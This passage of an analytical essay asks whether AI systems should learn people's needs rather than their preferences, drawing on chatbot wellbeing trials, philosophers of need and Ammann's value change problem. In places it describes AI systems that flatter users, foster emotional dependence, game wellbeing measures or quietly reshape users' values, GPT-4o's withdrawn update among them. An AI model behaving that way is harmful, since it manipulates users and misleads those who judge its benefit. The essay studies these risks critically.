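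PN is a poor guide to precautions, though. Colton wants a theory of need to cover seat belts and vaccinations, which protect people from harms that probably won't happen. A driver who arrives safely would almost certainly have done so without a seat belt, so the belt's PN for that trip is close to zero. A needs learner would also have to consider how bad the rare accident would be. The formula also leaves the designer to define "well".

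### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People may want a chatbot's company whether or not it does them any good, so chatbots are a useful test of whether signals of wanting and benefit diverge. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

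A preference learner might well use the time people spend as a signal. Participants spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. So the version people used most was not worse for them, and a needs signal would have given little reason to overrule the preference signal. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers held time constant even though the assigned version affected how long people talked.

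Usage time and loneliness scores lead to different conclusions when users are compared with each other. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. A system that counted minutes would have treated the heaviest users as its most satisfied, even though a questionnaire would have shown that they were lonelier.

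The questionnaire could not have shown whether the chatbot was the cause, because participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have talked more. The links were also small. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the research questions the team registered in advance, which compare voices and topics rather than amounts of use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show how they would have fared without one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that the season or holidays could explain that.

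### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated wanting from liking more directly. They altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults one version and either emotional or political topics to discuss with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

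The table gives the average difference between the warmer versions and the colder ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and health is in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
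| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

A learner trained on first-session ratings would have chosen a warmer model. It would have made the same choice if it had kept collecting ratings, even though the warmer model's advantage shrank by more than half. Its designers would have learned from the health measures that a month of extra warmth brought no detectable benefit.

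That is a useful but weak warning, because maximising the health scores would not have favoured the colder models either. A learner that broke the tie by what people liked would have picked a warmer model.

The comparison between topics comes closer to showing that people can want more of something that benefits them less. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the model 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics and were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, but their emotional health was 0.06 SD lower at the end of the month. That difference is small, only enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile. The emotional group also rated the model 4.3 points less helpful, so a learner that asked users about helpfulness would have had a sign of the problem without measuring anyone's health.

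This group may not have been harmed. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between them and people who had only one conversation with the AI. The group that discussed politics did better than the people who had one conversation. Participants weren't randomly assigned between these two trials, but the pattern suggests that emotional conversations took up time that could have been better spent on other conversations.

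The clearest sign of trouble was that some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers classified 23% of participants this way over the month, using sadness when conversations ended as the measure of wanting. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warmer rather than a colder model, and for every 11 given both a warmer model and emotional topics. A designer can look for the pattern without any theory of needs by asking people about both liking and wanting more than once. The theory helps the designer decide what to do about it. Preference learning gives no built-in reason to trust liking over wanting, but the health scores suggest that satisfying the stronger wanting did not benefit people.

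A needs learner would require a lot of data to detect effects this small. A simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 SD, though fewer if researchers adjust for where people started, as Kirk and colleagues did. The learner would also have to wait a month for this signal, compared with seconds for a thumbs-up.

### Does a chatbot meet the need for company?

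Testing whether chatbots satisfy a need requires comparing them with something else. In a University of British Columbia (UBC) study, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.

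*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games in a 21-day trial and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. The trial had 183 participants, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The same summary says that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. People can evidently form a habit around an activity that meets no deep need, and a learner that took habit as evidence of need would have ranked the word games above the chatbot.

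In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to do so at the end. Those who were more engaged at the end spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. A preference learner would count a year of continued use as success. But the researchers measured in-person contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and turn to the chatbot. The study is a reason to run a long trial that measures both use and wellbeing, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused harm.

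### When taking something away causes the harm

An addict in withdrawal suffers harm without the drug. If harm alone makes something a need, he needs the drug. The philosopher Garrett Thomson tried to exclude such cases by requiring that a need be inescapable. *The Philosophy of Need*, a Metapsychology review of an essay collection, explains that a need fails this test if it rests on a desire the person would be better off not having.

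A needs learner could make the same mistake with a companion chatbot. Suppose 80% of users feel well while they keep it, but only 50% feel well after the company takes it away. The PN of the chatbot is at least 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, and the learner might conclude that many users need it. But if 80% of similar people who never had the chatbot also feel well, using them as the comparison group lowers that limit to zero.

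The first comparison measures dependence, while the second measures benefit. Measuring benefit requires people whom the chatbot has never reached, as does the inaction baseline for preferences. So even if we target needs instead of preferences, we still have to separate what the system has done to a person from what she would have been like anyway.

### Who decides what people need?

The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars choosing between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. Exercise serves their health, while the library serves an aim peculiar to scholars. An AI system that learns needs would therefore apparently have to buy the equipment, even though the scholars want the library extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to explain why critics consider distribution by need paternalistic.

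One reply is that autonomy is a need too, so overruling the scholars frustrates one of their needs. Another is that needs have a threshold. Scholars who are already fit enough would benefit from more exercise but don't need it, so the system can follow their preference. How much the system interferes then depends on where the threshold is. Colton argues that, as people ordinarily use the word "need", the threshold is roughly a life that is going well, while other philosophers set it as low as bare survival or as high as flourishing. If it were flourishing, the system would intervene a great deal.

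*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, offers a different answer. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to steer her towards her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", and it would also let users choose a system that simply follows instructions. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it brings back the problem that needs were supposed to avoid, because consent is a preference and can change. Alice authorised her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later withdrew the authorisation. Medical evidence can establish which meal is healthier, but not which of her two instructions should count. A system sold by monthly subscription would also have some reason to influence whether users renew their consent.

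Watkins and Human point out that an AI system with authority to determine a patient's needs would have much more power than one that only offers options. In a companion paper, they warn that knowing people's needs could help a system manipulate them, for example by meeting a need only if the person does something in return.

### Are the lists too thin?

In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, Soper describes a dilemma. A theory that names only very general needs, such as avoiding serious harm, will offend few people but give policymakers little help. The more exactly the theory specifies what people need, the more it risks presenting one culture's way of life as everyone's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how stated needs vary, using the example of Bedouin who say they need camels and young New Yorkers who say they need fast internet.

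Doyal and Gough add intermediate needs, such as clean water, adequate housing and close relationships, to their two universal needs, health and autonomy. The intermediate needs contribute to both everywhere, though what satisfies them differs from place to place. This longer list still leaves most of an AI system's decisions open. Fish curry and lentil stew both meet Maria's need for dinner, so a system that learns only her needs has no basis for choosing which to offer her.

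This matters less if needs only set limits. The app could rule out menus that would damage Maria's health and use her preferences for everything else. But it could still change her preferences among the remaining dishes, for example by continuing to promote the stew. Needs would protect her from the worst results of this influence, such as malnutrition, but wouldn't give the app a stable target for choosing dinner.

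### When needs conflict

Suppose an 85-year-old woman who has fallen twice could stay at home or move into a care home. The scores below, out of 10, show how well each option would meet her needs.

| | Health | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Own home | 4 | 8 |
| Care home | 7 | 4 |

With equal weights, her own home scores higher than the care home, 6.0 to 5.5. If health gets 70% of the weight, the care home scores higher, 6.1 to 5.2. A list of needs doesn't include these weights, just as the scores of Alice's past, present and future selves didn't show how much each self should count.

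A defender of needs could say that the conflict is really between two satisfiers. Handrails, an alarm and a daily visitor might keep her safe at home, and the visitor would also provide company. Max-Neef called satisfiers that meet several needs at once "synergic", and an AI system that knew many of them could help a lot here. But some conflicts have no such solution. Human and Watkins note that meeting one person's need can make it harder to meet someone else's. For example, if a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it, no other satisfier would meet both patients' needs.

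### Can a system game a measure of need?

A needs learner has to infer health and relatedness from measures such as blood tests, step counts and questionnaire answers, and it can improve some of these measures without helping anyone. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer models improved people's mood just after a conversation but not their emotional health over the month. A company that surveyed its users after each chat would have recorded a benefit that didn't last.

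Influence can also change how people answer questions about their needs. The warmer models moved participants about 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. If a woman counts her chatbot when a questionnaire asks how many friends she can turn to, her score for social health may rise although she knows nobody new. A lonely man who has stopped expecting company may report that he is content. Adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what is available, involve the same problem, but here it affects the measure that was supposed to correct for it.

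Designers can make wellbeing measures harder to game by waiting several weeks before measuring, using several measures, and including some that conversation is unlikely to change directly, such as hospital admissions. They can also keep the wellbeing data out of training and use it only to check the finished system. This removes the direct reward for gaming the measure, but a company that tests many versions and keeps whichever scores best is still selecting for the score. Krueger and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of selection can favour influence that no individual learner was trying to exert.

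## Are needs themselves made by society and technology?

Technology can change what people must have in order to meet their needs. Suppose so many people in a town order food through a delivery app that the last grocery shop closes. A man without a smartphone then has trouble getting dinner, although his body needs the same food as before. Needs may therefore be less stable than they seem.

People who say that society makes needs can mean three different things:

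- Society shapes the satisfiers, so that meeting an old need takes new goods.
- Society creates new needs, which nobody had before.
- Society decides which requirements people call needs, and therefore which ones get attention and money.

If only the things that satisfy needs change, a system that learns needs can keep its list of needs and update what satisfies each one. If society creates needs, the list has to change too, and the system may be one of the causes. If "need" is a label that some people have the power to apply, data about needs will partly reflect who had that power.

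### Linen shirts and missing buses

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith counted as necessaries both the goods that keep people alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people to go without. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in his day, a respectable labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. *Adam Smith's Linen Shirt* (Pollock, 2011) quotes Smith's explanation that people would have assumed only "extreme bad conduct" could make a man so poor. Going without the shirt therefore harmed him even when he didn't need it for warmth.

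The British sociologist Peter Townsend concluded from changes like this that no need is absolute. In the lecture *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983), the economist Amartya Sen accepts the changes but rejects the conclusion. He points out that an absolute need doesn't have to stay fixed over time, since what it takes to meet it can depend on circumstances. He also distinguishes between achieving less than other people and achieving too little because one has fallen behind them. For example, someone who wants an uncrowded beach has to know about a beach that others don't. She needs this advantage only to get the beach to herself, and doesn't care whether she is doing better than anyone else.

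Sen's own theory concerns capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. It gives its owner the capability to move around, which may give her pleasure. Sen thinks the capability is the right measure of how well someone lives, because a disabled person may own a bicycle he can't ride, and a cheerful person may be happy without being able to go anywhere. In his view, poverty is absolute when measured in capabilities but often relative when measured in commodities.

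| Capability | Where few people own the commodity | Where most people own it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing in public without shame | No linen shirt required | Linen shirt required |
| Keeping up with school lessons | No television required | Television may be required |
| Getting around | Public transport may be enough | Car required if public transport is poor |
| Buying and storing food | Shops suit people without refrigerators | Shops may assume that people have one |

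So a family without a car can become worse off when its neighbours buy cars, even if nobody takes anything from it directly. The family's need to get to work and the shops hasn't changed.

Sen also uses the Dutch famine of 1944–45 to show why needs can't be wholly relative. Nearly everybody was going hungry, so the gap between the poorest people and the rest may not have widened much, and a purely relative measure could have missed the famine.

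This account suits a needs learner well. The learner could keep "able to appear in public without shame" on its list permanently while updating its estimate of what that takes. But the need stays stable partly because its wording is abstract. If we describe a need abstractly enough, almost any change becomes a change of satisfier, and the learner gets less guidance about what to do. Society also determines both what is shameful and which goods prevent shame. Sen allows that needs themselves can vary between societies, but thinks the usual examples show people needing more commodities to meet the same need.

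### Can production create a need?

Karl Marx made a stronger claim in his 1857 introduction to the *Grundrisse*. He argued that production gives people objects to consume, determines how they consume them, and makes them feel a need for those objects. In his view, hunger satisfied by eating cooked meat with a knife and fork is different from hunger satisfied by tearing at raw meat with hands and teeth. Needs also influence production, since they give producers a reason to produce.

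The meat example doesn't settle the question, because both diners need roughly the same nourishment, and Sen could say that they have the same need but different satisfiers. Marx's other example is a work of art, which creates a public that can enjoy it. Nobody could have missed symphonies before anyone had composed one. But Marx uses "need" for anything people come to feel they require. In the stricter sense, people who love symphonies need them only if going without them does serious harm.

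A century later, Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, turned the same observation into an argument against economic growth as a goal. The economist's reasoning has four steps:

1. The usual case for producing more goods is that they satisfy urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. In particular, the process that satisfies the want must not have created it.
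3. As a society becomes richer, production creates more of the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising.
4. The urgency of these wants therefore can't justify more production, and people may be no better off with more goods than with fewer.

In support of the third step, a later edition of the book puts advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though not all of it was spent on creating wants. Galbraith adds that nobody has to tell a hungry man he needs food.

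Galbraith doesn't object to wants just because they are strange. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and chamber pots the next, it would make sense to help him find these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith also imagines a humanitarian who keeps asking passers-by for money for more hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full.

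Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 article, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). He accepts that people learn most of their wants from others, and thinks the innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he rejects the inference that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, sometimes with the help of poets, and few people think this makes the pupils' enjoyment worthless.

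Hayek also objects to the third step, where he thinks Galbraith's wording is ambiguous. Saying that wants "depend on" production suggests that producers determine what people want, but each producer is only one influence among many. Its competitors try to persuade the same customers to buy something else, and the customers also learn from one another. Hayek concedes that if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

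Hayek is right that a learned want can be important. Galbraith's own hospital example also counts against his second step, because the injured pedestrians urgently need beds even though the doctor caused their injuries. But the example supports the narrower conclusion that the hospital can't use its full beds as evidence of how much good it does, and Hayek's reply doesn't refute this. Similarly, a teacher can't justify poetry lessons just by showing that her pupils now want poems. She has to explain why their lives are better than they would have been without the lessons, and she may well be able to.

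When a system has helped create a want or a need, satisfying it is weak evidence that the system benefits anyone.

Hayek's point about competing influences is harder to apply to AI. An assistant that adapts to one person in private has more chances to influence her than an advertiser does. The shifts in the experiments on writing assistants and social media feeds were far too small to count as determining what people want. But Hayek also argued that the example of other consumers offsets a single producer's influence, and that protection would be weaker if a person's friends used the same assistant she did.

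### True and false needs

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, went further than Galbraith. Galbraith thought that created wants were a poor reason to produce more. Marcuse thought that some of them kept people from being free. His argument runs as follows:

1. Society has always shaped human needs beyond the biological ones.
2. Some needs serve particular interests by keeping people in their place, and they perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. These needs are false.
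3. A false need remains false even if a person identifies with it completely and enjoys satisfying it.
4. Only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing at a level the society can afford, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

Marcuse classes most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and follow advertisements as false needs. An employee might come home exhausted, watch television until bedtime, and feel just rested enough to go back to a job that makes nobody better off. Marcuse would say that her contentment helps preserve the arrangement that exhausts her.

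Marcuse says that individuals must judge for themselves which needs are false, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. As long as others manipulate them, their answer isn't really theirs. He also says that no tribunal can justly decide for them. Until people are free, then, nobody is both competent and entitled to apply his distinction between true and false needs.

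Hayek's reply to Galbraith also counts against part of this argument. A need doesn't become false just because someone else profits from it. Bakers profit from hunger, which is still a real need. But Marcuse also defines false needs by their effects, and that part of his definition is easier to defend. Researchers can study whether an evening of television helps the employee recover or leaves her too tired to look for a better job. They can do this without deciding whether her wish to watch is truly her own.

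The third step raises a problem that a needs learner can't ignore, because a person can sincerely say she needs something and still be repeating what the system taught her to say. The co-writing experiment is a small example, since people whose opinions the assistant had shifted mostly didn't notice its slant. But Marcuse gives no test for when someone is free enough to judge, and he treats society's influence as nearly total. He says people had long been conditioned before radio and television reached them, so on his view no unconditioned comparison group exists.

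To find out whether a particular chatbot has distorted people's judgement of what they need, a designer can ask people who have never used it. Society will have shaped their answers too, but the designer only needs answers that the chatbot hasn't shaped.

### Who decides what to call a need?

Nearly everyone agrees that a homeless person needs shelter, but the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who wrote about needs in the late 1980s, points out that people often disagree about what that requires. Some might say the person needs a bed in a hostel, others a subsidised flat or a job that pays enough for the rent, and each answer makes different people responsible. *Outline for a critical theory of needs*, a study of her early work, sets out the conflicts she describes. People struggle to get a need accepted as a legitimate political claim, they dispute how to interpret it once accepted, and state officials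 respond with policies of their own. In an interview on MR Online, Fraser says such struggles go on continually in all societies.

Interpretations of this kind can enter an AI system through its data. Suppose a council trains a system on records from home visits to elderly people, and the form has boxes for meals and medication but none for company. The system will learn that elderly people need meals and medication, but not that they need company. More records on the same form wouldn't correct this. A business that sells companion chatbots might instead describe loneliness as a need for someone to talk to at any hour, a need its product meets.

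But whether people suffer without something doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it a need. Sen gives an example from the measurement of poverty. British researchers often counted people as poor if their income fell below the official scale for Supplementary Benefit, a payment to people with low incomes. If the government raised the payments, the poverty line rose and more people counted as poor. It could reduce the number by cutting the payments. Sen objects that cutting help doesn't make anyone less deprived. A needs learner that took its threshold from official policy would have the same defect.

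*On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"* (2020) finds a similar gap in Fraser's work, arguing that she "leaves needs without foundation". If there are only competing interpretations, it is unclear why the homeless man's account should count for more than his landlord's. Fraser does offer a way to compare interpretations, by asking how open and equal the discussion was and whether an interpretation disadvantages some groups. She also wants justified claims about needs to become social rights, so that officials can't use a person's needs as an excuse to manage her life. Both ideas rely on values such as equality, which someone then has to defend.

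Doyal and Gough, who identify health and autonomy as the two universal needs, offer the kind of foundation the critic wants. They argue that relativists who deny universal needs undermine their own position when they say that one group oppresses another, because that claim relies on an idea of harm that holds for both groups. They define serious harm as whatever prevents people from pursuing their own vision of a good life. A nun and a racing driver want different lives, but neither can live as she wishes if she is too ill to get up or can't understand her choices.

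The argument is convincing for health and for a modest kind of autonomy, because living by any set of rules requires being able to understand and act on them. It is less clear that everyone needs the ability to question the rules, because a devout person might regard obedience as part of the good life. The argument also doesn't settle whether the homeless man needs a hostel or a flat. To decide such questions, Doyal and Gough recommend combining scientific knowledge with people's experience of their own lives, and making the final decision democratically.

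### When a system creates the need it meets

A system that learns people's needs can still change those needs. If a need is whatever a person suffers serious harm by lacking, roughly as Wiggins defines it, then anyone who can make it seriously harmful to go without a product can create a need for it. Human and Watkins note that AI is already creating needs that earlier generations didn't have. A system that aims to meet needs can count each new dependence as a success.

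Suppose a man has four needs, and three of them are met. A system that scores the share of needs met gives him 75%. The system then gets him so used to talking with it every night that he can't sleep otherwise. He now has five needs, the system reliably meets the new one, and his score rises to 80%, though he is no better off. Counting unmet needs instead would remove the reward for creating the dependence, because he has one unmet need before and after, but it wouldn't penalise the system for creating it.

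The history of GPT-4o, the chatbot model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, shows how the problem might arise in practice. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model or preferred its warmer style, and some described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Users protested again after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though by then only subscribers could choose it.

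A preference learner could easily have inferred from the protests that many people wanted the model back. It is harder to establish whether they needed it. A novelist who liked its prose may have been annoyed for a week and then adapted to the new model. Others may have objected only to losing the model without warning. The protests came from the people who minded most, so they don't show how common each reaction was.

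But suppose that one user really did need GPT-4o. She had talked to it every evening for a year and gradually stopped phoning her sister. Her need for company was met at 7 out of 10 when she had her sister, and still at 7 while she used the chatbot. When the model was no longer available, the score fell to 4, and she slept badly and missed work.

By the definition based on harm, she needed GPT-4o in August. A needs learner would count the model's return as a gain of 3 points and its retirement in February as a loss of 3, so it would advise the company to keep the model running. Yet the chatbot never raised her score above its starting level. She is like the pedestrians in Galbraith's example, who need hospital beds because the doctor knocked them over with his car.

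The company still couldn't ignore her, just as a doctor who injures someone has more reason than anyone else to treat him. If she would recover once she started phoning her sister again, the company could have helped by giving her more time, warning her clearly and reducing her use gradually. What it owes her now is a separate question from how much credit the product deserves, but in a system that only counts needs met, both get the same answer.

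### Three ways to exclude induced needs

A designer could count only basic needs, such as health, autonomy and company. A nightly conversation with GPT-4o would then be a satisfier, meaning a way to meet a need, and making someone dependent on it would not add to their list of needs. This fixes the calculation in which the man's score rose from 75% to 80%, but not the woman's case, because she needed company all along. The chatbot became necessary for meeting that need when she stopped phoning her sister, much as a car becomes necessary when a town loses its buses. If the system is scored on the difference it makes compared with being switched off today, its score rises from zero to 3 points as she loses touch with her sister.

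Another possibility is to add a need for independence. People value independence, and Doyal and Gough's need for autonomy might already include it. But people depend on many things that make their lives better, such as insulin, spectacles and friends. The table compares the chatbot with a wheelchair, using invented scores for the need each is supposed to meet.

| | Before | While using it | Soon after losing it |
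|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Companion chatbot | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The wheelchair's owner depends on it heavily, since losing it would lower his score by 5 points. A rule against dependence would count against the wheelchair more than the chatbot, although only the wheelchair helps. Comparing scores with the first column is more useful. The wheelchair raises its owner's score by 5 points, and losing it would leave him no worse off than before he had it. The chatbot doesn't raise the woman's score, and losing it would leave her 3 points worse off than before she had it.

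A possible loss matters more when it is more likely. A person can replace a broken wheelchair with a similar one from another company. But GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years, from May 2024 to February 2026, and OpenAI could remove it for everyone at once. Designers should therefore treat dependence on a particular model as a serious drawback, even when people seem to be doing well with it.

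But the first column isn't always a fair standard. A child's abilities before she started school are a poor guide to what she could have done at 16 without it. If the woman's sister had moved abroad during the year, the woman's score might have fallen to 4 even if she had never used the chatbot, and the chatbot would deserve credit for keeping it at 7. The right comparison is with how she would have fared over the same period without the chatbot, which is the inaction baseline again.

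The remaining reply is to judge the process that created the need. On this view, Galbraith's doctor is at fault for how he fills the beds, whatever the patients' scores are afterwards. This seems right, and it explains why a company that deliberately discouraged people from seeing their families would be acting badly even if its chatbot were an excellent companion. But the poetry teacher also creates a want that she then satisfies. Under a rule against creating any need that one then satisfies, she would be at fault too, so the designer needs a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable influence, as was the case with preferences.

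Judging the process also doesn't settle what a system should do for someone who is already dependent, because finding that the company acted badly doesn't improve the woman's sleep.

### A list of needs that the public revises

If neither a fixed list nor an individual's own testimony is reliable enough, people could decide together what everyone needs. The UK's Minimum Income Standard has been set this way since 2008. Researchers, now at Loughborough University, bring together groups of pensioners, parents and working-age adults without children. Each group goes through a home room by room and agrees on what items a household like theirs needs for an acceptable minimum standard of living, what quality they should be and how long they should last. Later groups check the lists, specialists advise on matters such as nutrition and heating, and the researchers calculate the total cost.

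The procedure is close to what Doyal and Gough recommend, because it combines expert knowledge with experience. It also requires people to justify their choices to one another. For example, someone who thinks every household needs a large television has to convince people who manage without one.

The groups have revised the lists several times.

| Item | How the groups' decisions changed |
|---|---|
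| Home computer and internet access | At first only for families with children at secondary school; from 2010 for all working-age households; from 2014 for pensioners too |
| Car | Not included in 2008; included for families with children from 2012 |
| Smartphone | Absent at first; later groups added it |
| Balanced diet, heating and suitable clothes | Included throughout |
| Means to take part in social life | Included throughout |

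The definition of the minimum has also stayed largely the same. It includes food, clothes and shelter, as well as the opportunities and choices that people need to take part in society.

This is roughly the pattern Sen's theory predicts. Parents added the car largely because they thought public transport no longer met families' needs, which is almost exactly his example. Pensioners who had managed without the internet in 2008 came to need it as shops, banks and public services moved online. The needs to travel, buy things and deal with officials stayed the same, but meeting them took more equipment.

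The evidence for stable needs is weaker than the table suggests, though. Later groups start from the definition that earlier ones agreed on, so some of the definition's stability comes from the method. The definition is also broad enough to fit very different lists. And the groups all come from one country and span less than two decades, which is a short time to look for new needs.

A needs learner could still use such lists to decide which satisfiers to update, and a company couldn't change the lists as easily as it could change its users' ratings. But the groups decide only what people need in society as it is, not whether society should have come to require it. If employers and benefit offices began to assume that every applicant had an AI assistant, a future group could reasonably add one to the list. People without an assistant would then lack something they needed, even if life had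 been better before anyone had to have one.

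## Which influence is acceptable, and what could a system aim at instead?

Whether designers target preferences or needs, they eventually have to decide which ways of changing people are acceptable.

### The value change problem

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 essay series, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that kept everyone's values fixed would never manipulate anyone into new ones, but it would also prevent the changes in values that come with growing up and learning from mistakes.

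Her argument has three premises:

- Human values are malleable.
- Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
- AI systems can affect how people's values change, and they will get better at it.

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that values are malleable. People's values change as they age, many values are vague or unfinished, and some people set out to acquire a value they don't yet hold. There is less evidence that AI changes values, since experiments have found shifts in opinion but not lasting changes in people's values.

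A designer needs a test to apply the premise about legitimacy. Ammann judges a change by how it came about. It is illegitimate to the extent that something impedes the person's ability to determine the change herself and to correct its course, for example by slowing or stopping it. Maria's conversations with her sister pass this test because she could argue back or change the subject. The app's promotion of lentil stew does less well, because Maria had little chance to resist if she didn't know that the app was reordering the menu to sell more lentils.

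The two parts of the test can conflict. When Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, she chose the arrangement herself, but its purpose was to stop her from changing course later. Ammann presents her account as preliminary and expects people to disagree about particular cases.

She uses the idea of "value collapse", in which a simple, explicit measure replaces a richer value, to explain how a system might prevent legitimate change. Suppose a woman who wants to be fit buys a watch that counts her steps. A year later she wants 10,000 steps a day and has stopped asking whether being fit might mean swimming or sleeping more. Nobody pushed her towards a bad value, but she has lost some of the curiosity that might have led her to a better one. A value learner that shows people a simple summary of what they care about could have the same effect.

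### Does anyone have to intend the change?

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann applies her test to recommender systems. Companies profit from predicting their users, so she expects these systems to make people's values simpler and more alike. For instance, an AI assistant might predict its user more accurately by getting them to ask for a burger and fries every time instead of occasionally trying something new.

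One of the researchers who proposed penalising preference shifts disputed part of this in a comment, arguing that clickbait gets a click now but may make the reader less predictable later. A system that plans ahead might even get more reward from a user whose values keep changing, provided each new set is easy to satisfy. The commenter also distinguished accidental influence, such as television's effect on how people spend their evenings, from influence that a system's objective rewards. Even a completely benevolent company would still have the problem, because its designers would have to specify which changes are legitimate.

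Ammann agreed with most of this, but replied that whether influence is accidental depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click isn't designed to change its users. But the company that runs it may be selecting for recommenders that do change them, as population-based training did in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

Her reply is persuasive. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, but much less for judging whether the influence was legitimate. If Maria couldn't see or resist how the app was changing her tastes, she had just as little control over the result whether or not the app benefited.

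### Four standards and one pupil

Hannah is 15 and learns the piano with an AI tutor. She loves film music and can't stand Arnold Schoenberg, whose music has few tunes that a beginner can follow. A year later, she loves Schoenberg and finds film music dull. Any of these tutors could have produced the change:

- An explaining tutor plays her short passages, tells her what to listen for, and puts on film music whenever she asks.
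- A shaming tutor praises her when she says she likes Schoenberg, and tells her that film music is for people who can't really hear.
- A restricted tutor loses its licence for film music. Hannah hears only difficult pieces, and decides that film music was never any good.

Suppose she would have said no at the start if asked whether she wanted to come to love Schoenberg. Suppose also that she has always wanted to become a better listener, but doesn't want anyone to bully her into it. The table shows whether each standard would permit the change.

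| Standard | Explaining tutor | Shaming tutor | Restricted tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She approved beforehand | No | No | No |
| The process left her judgement intact | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Her meta-preferences permit it | Yes | No | Doubtful |

Neither Hannah's approval beforehand nor her approval afterward distinguishes between the three tutors, because both concern the result and not the method. Her approval beforehand also depends on what she is asked. She would have said no to loving Schoenberg but yes to learning about music, and that general consent would have covered the tutor who shames as well as the one who explains.

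The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work on aspiration Ammann draws on, explains why requiring specific approval is too strict. Someone who takes a music appreciation class wants to value music more than she does now, but she can't yet fully explain why, because the class is meant to help her understand the reasons. A rule that requires the consent of every earlier and later self, such as ParetoUD, would therefore also rule out the tutor who explains.

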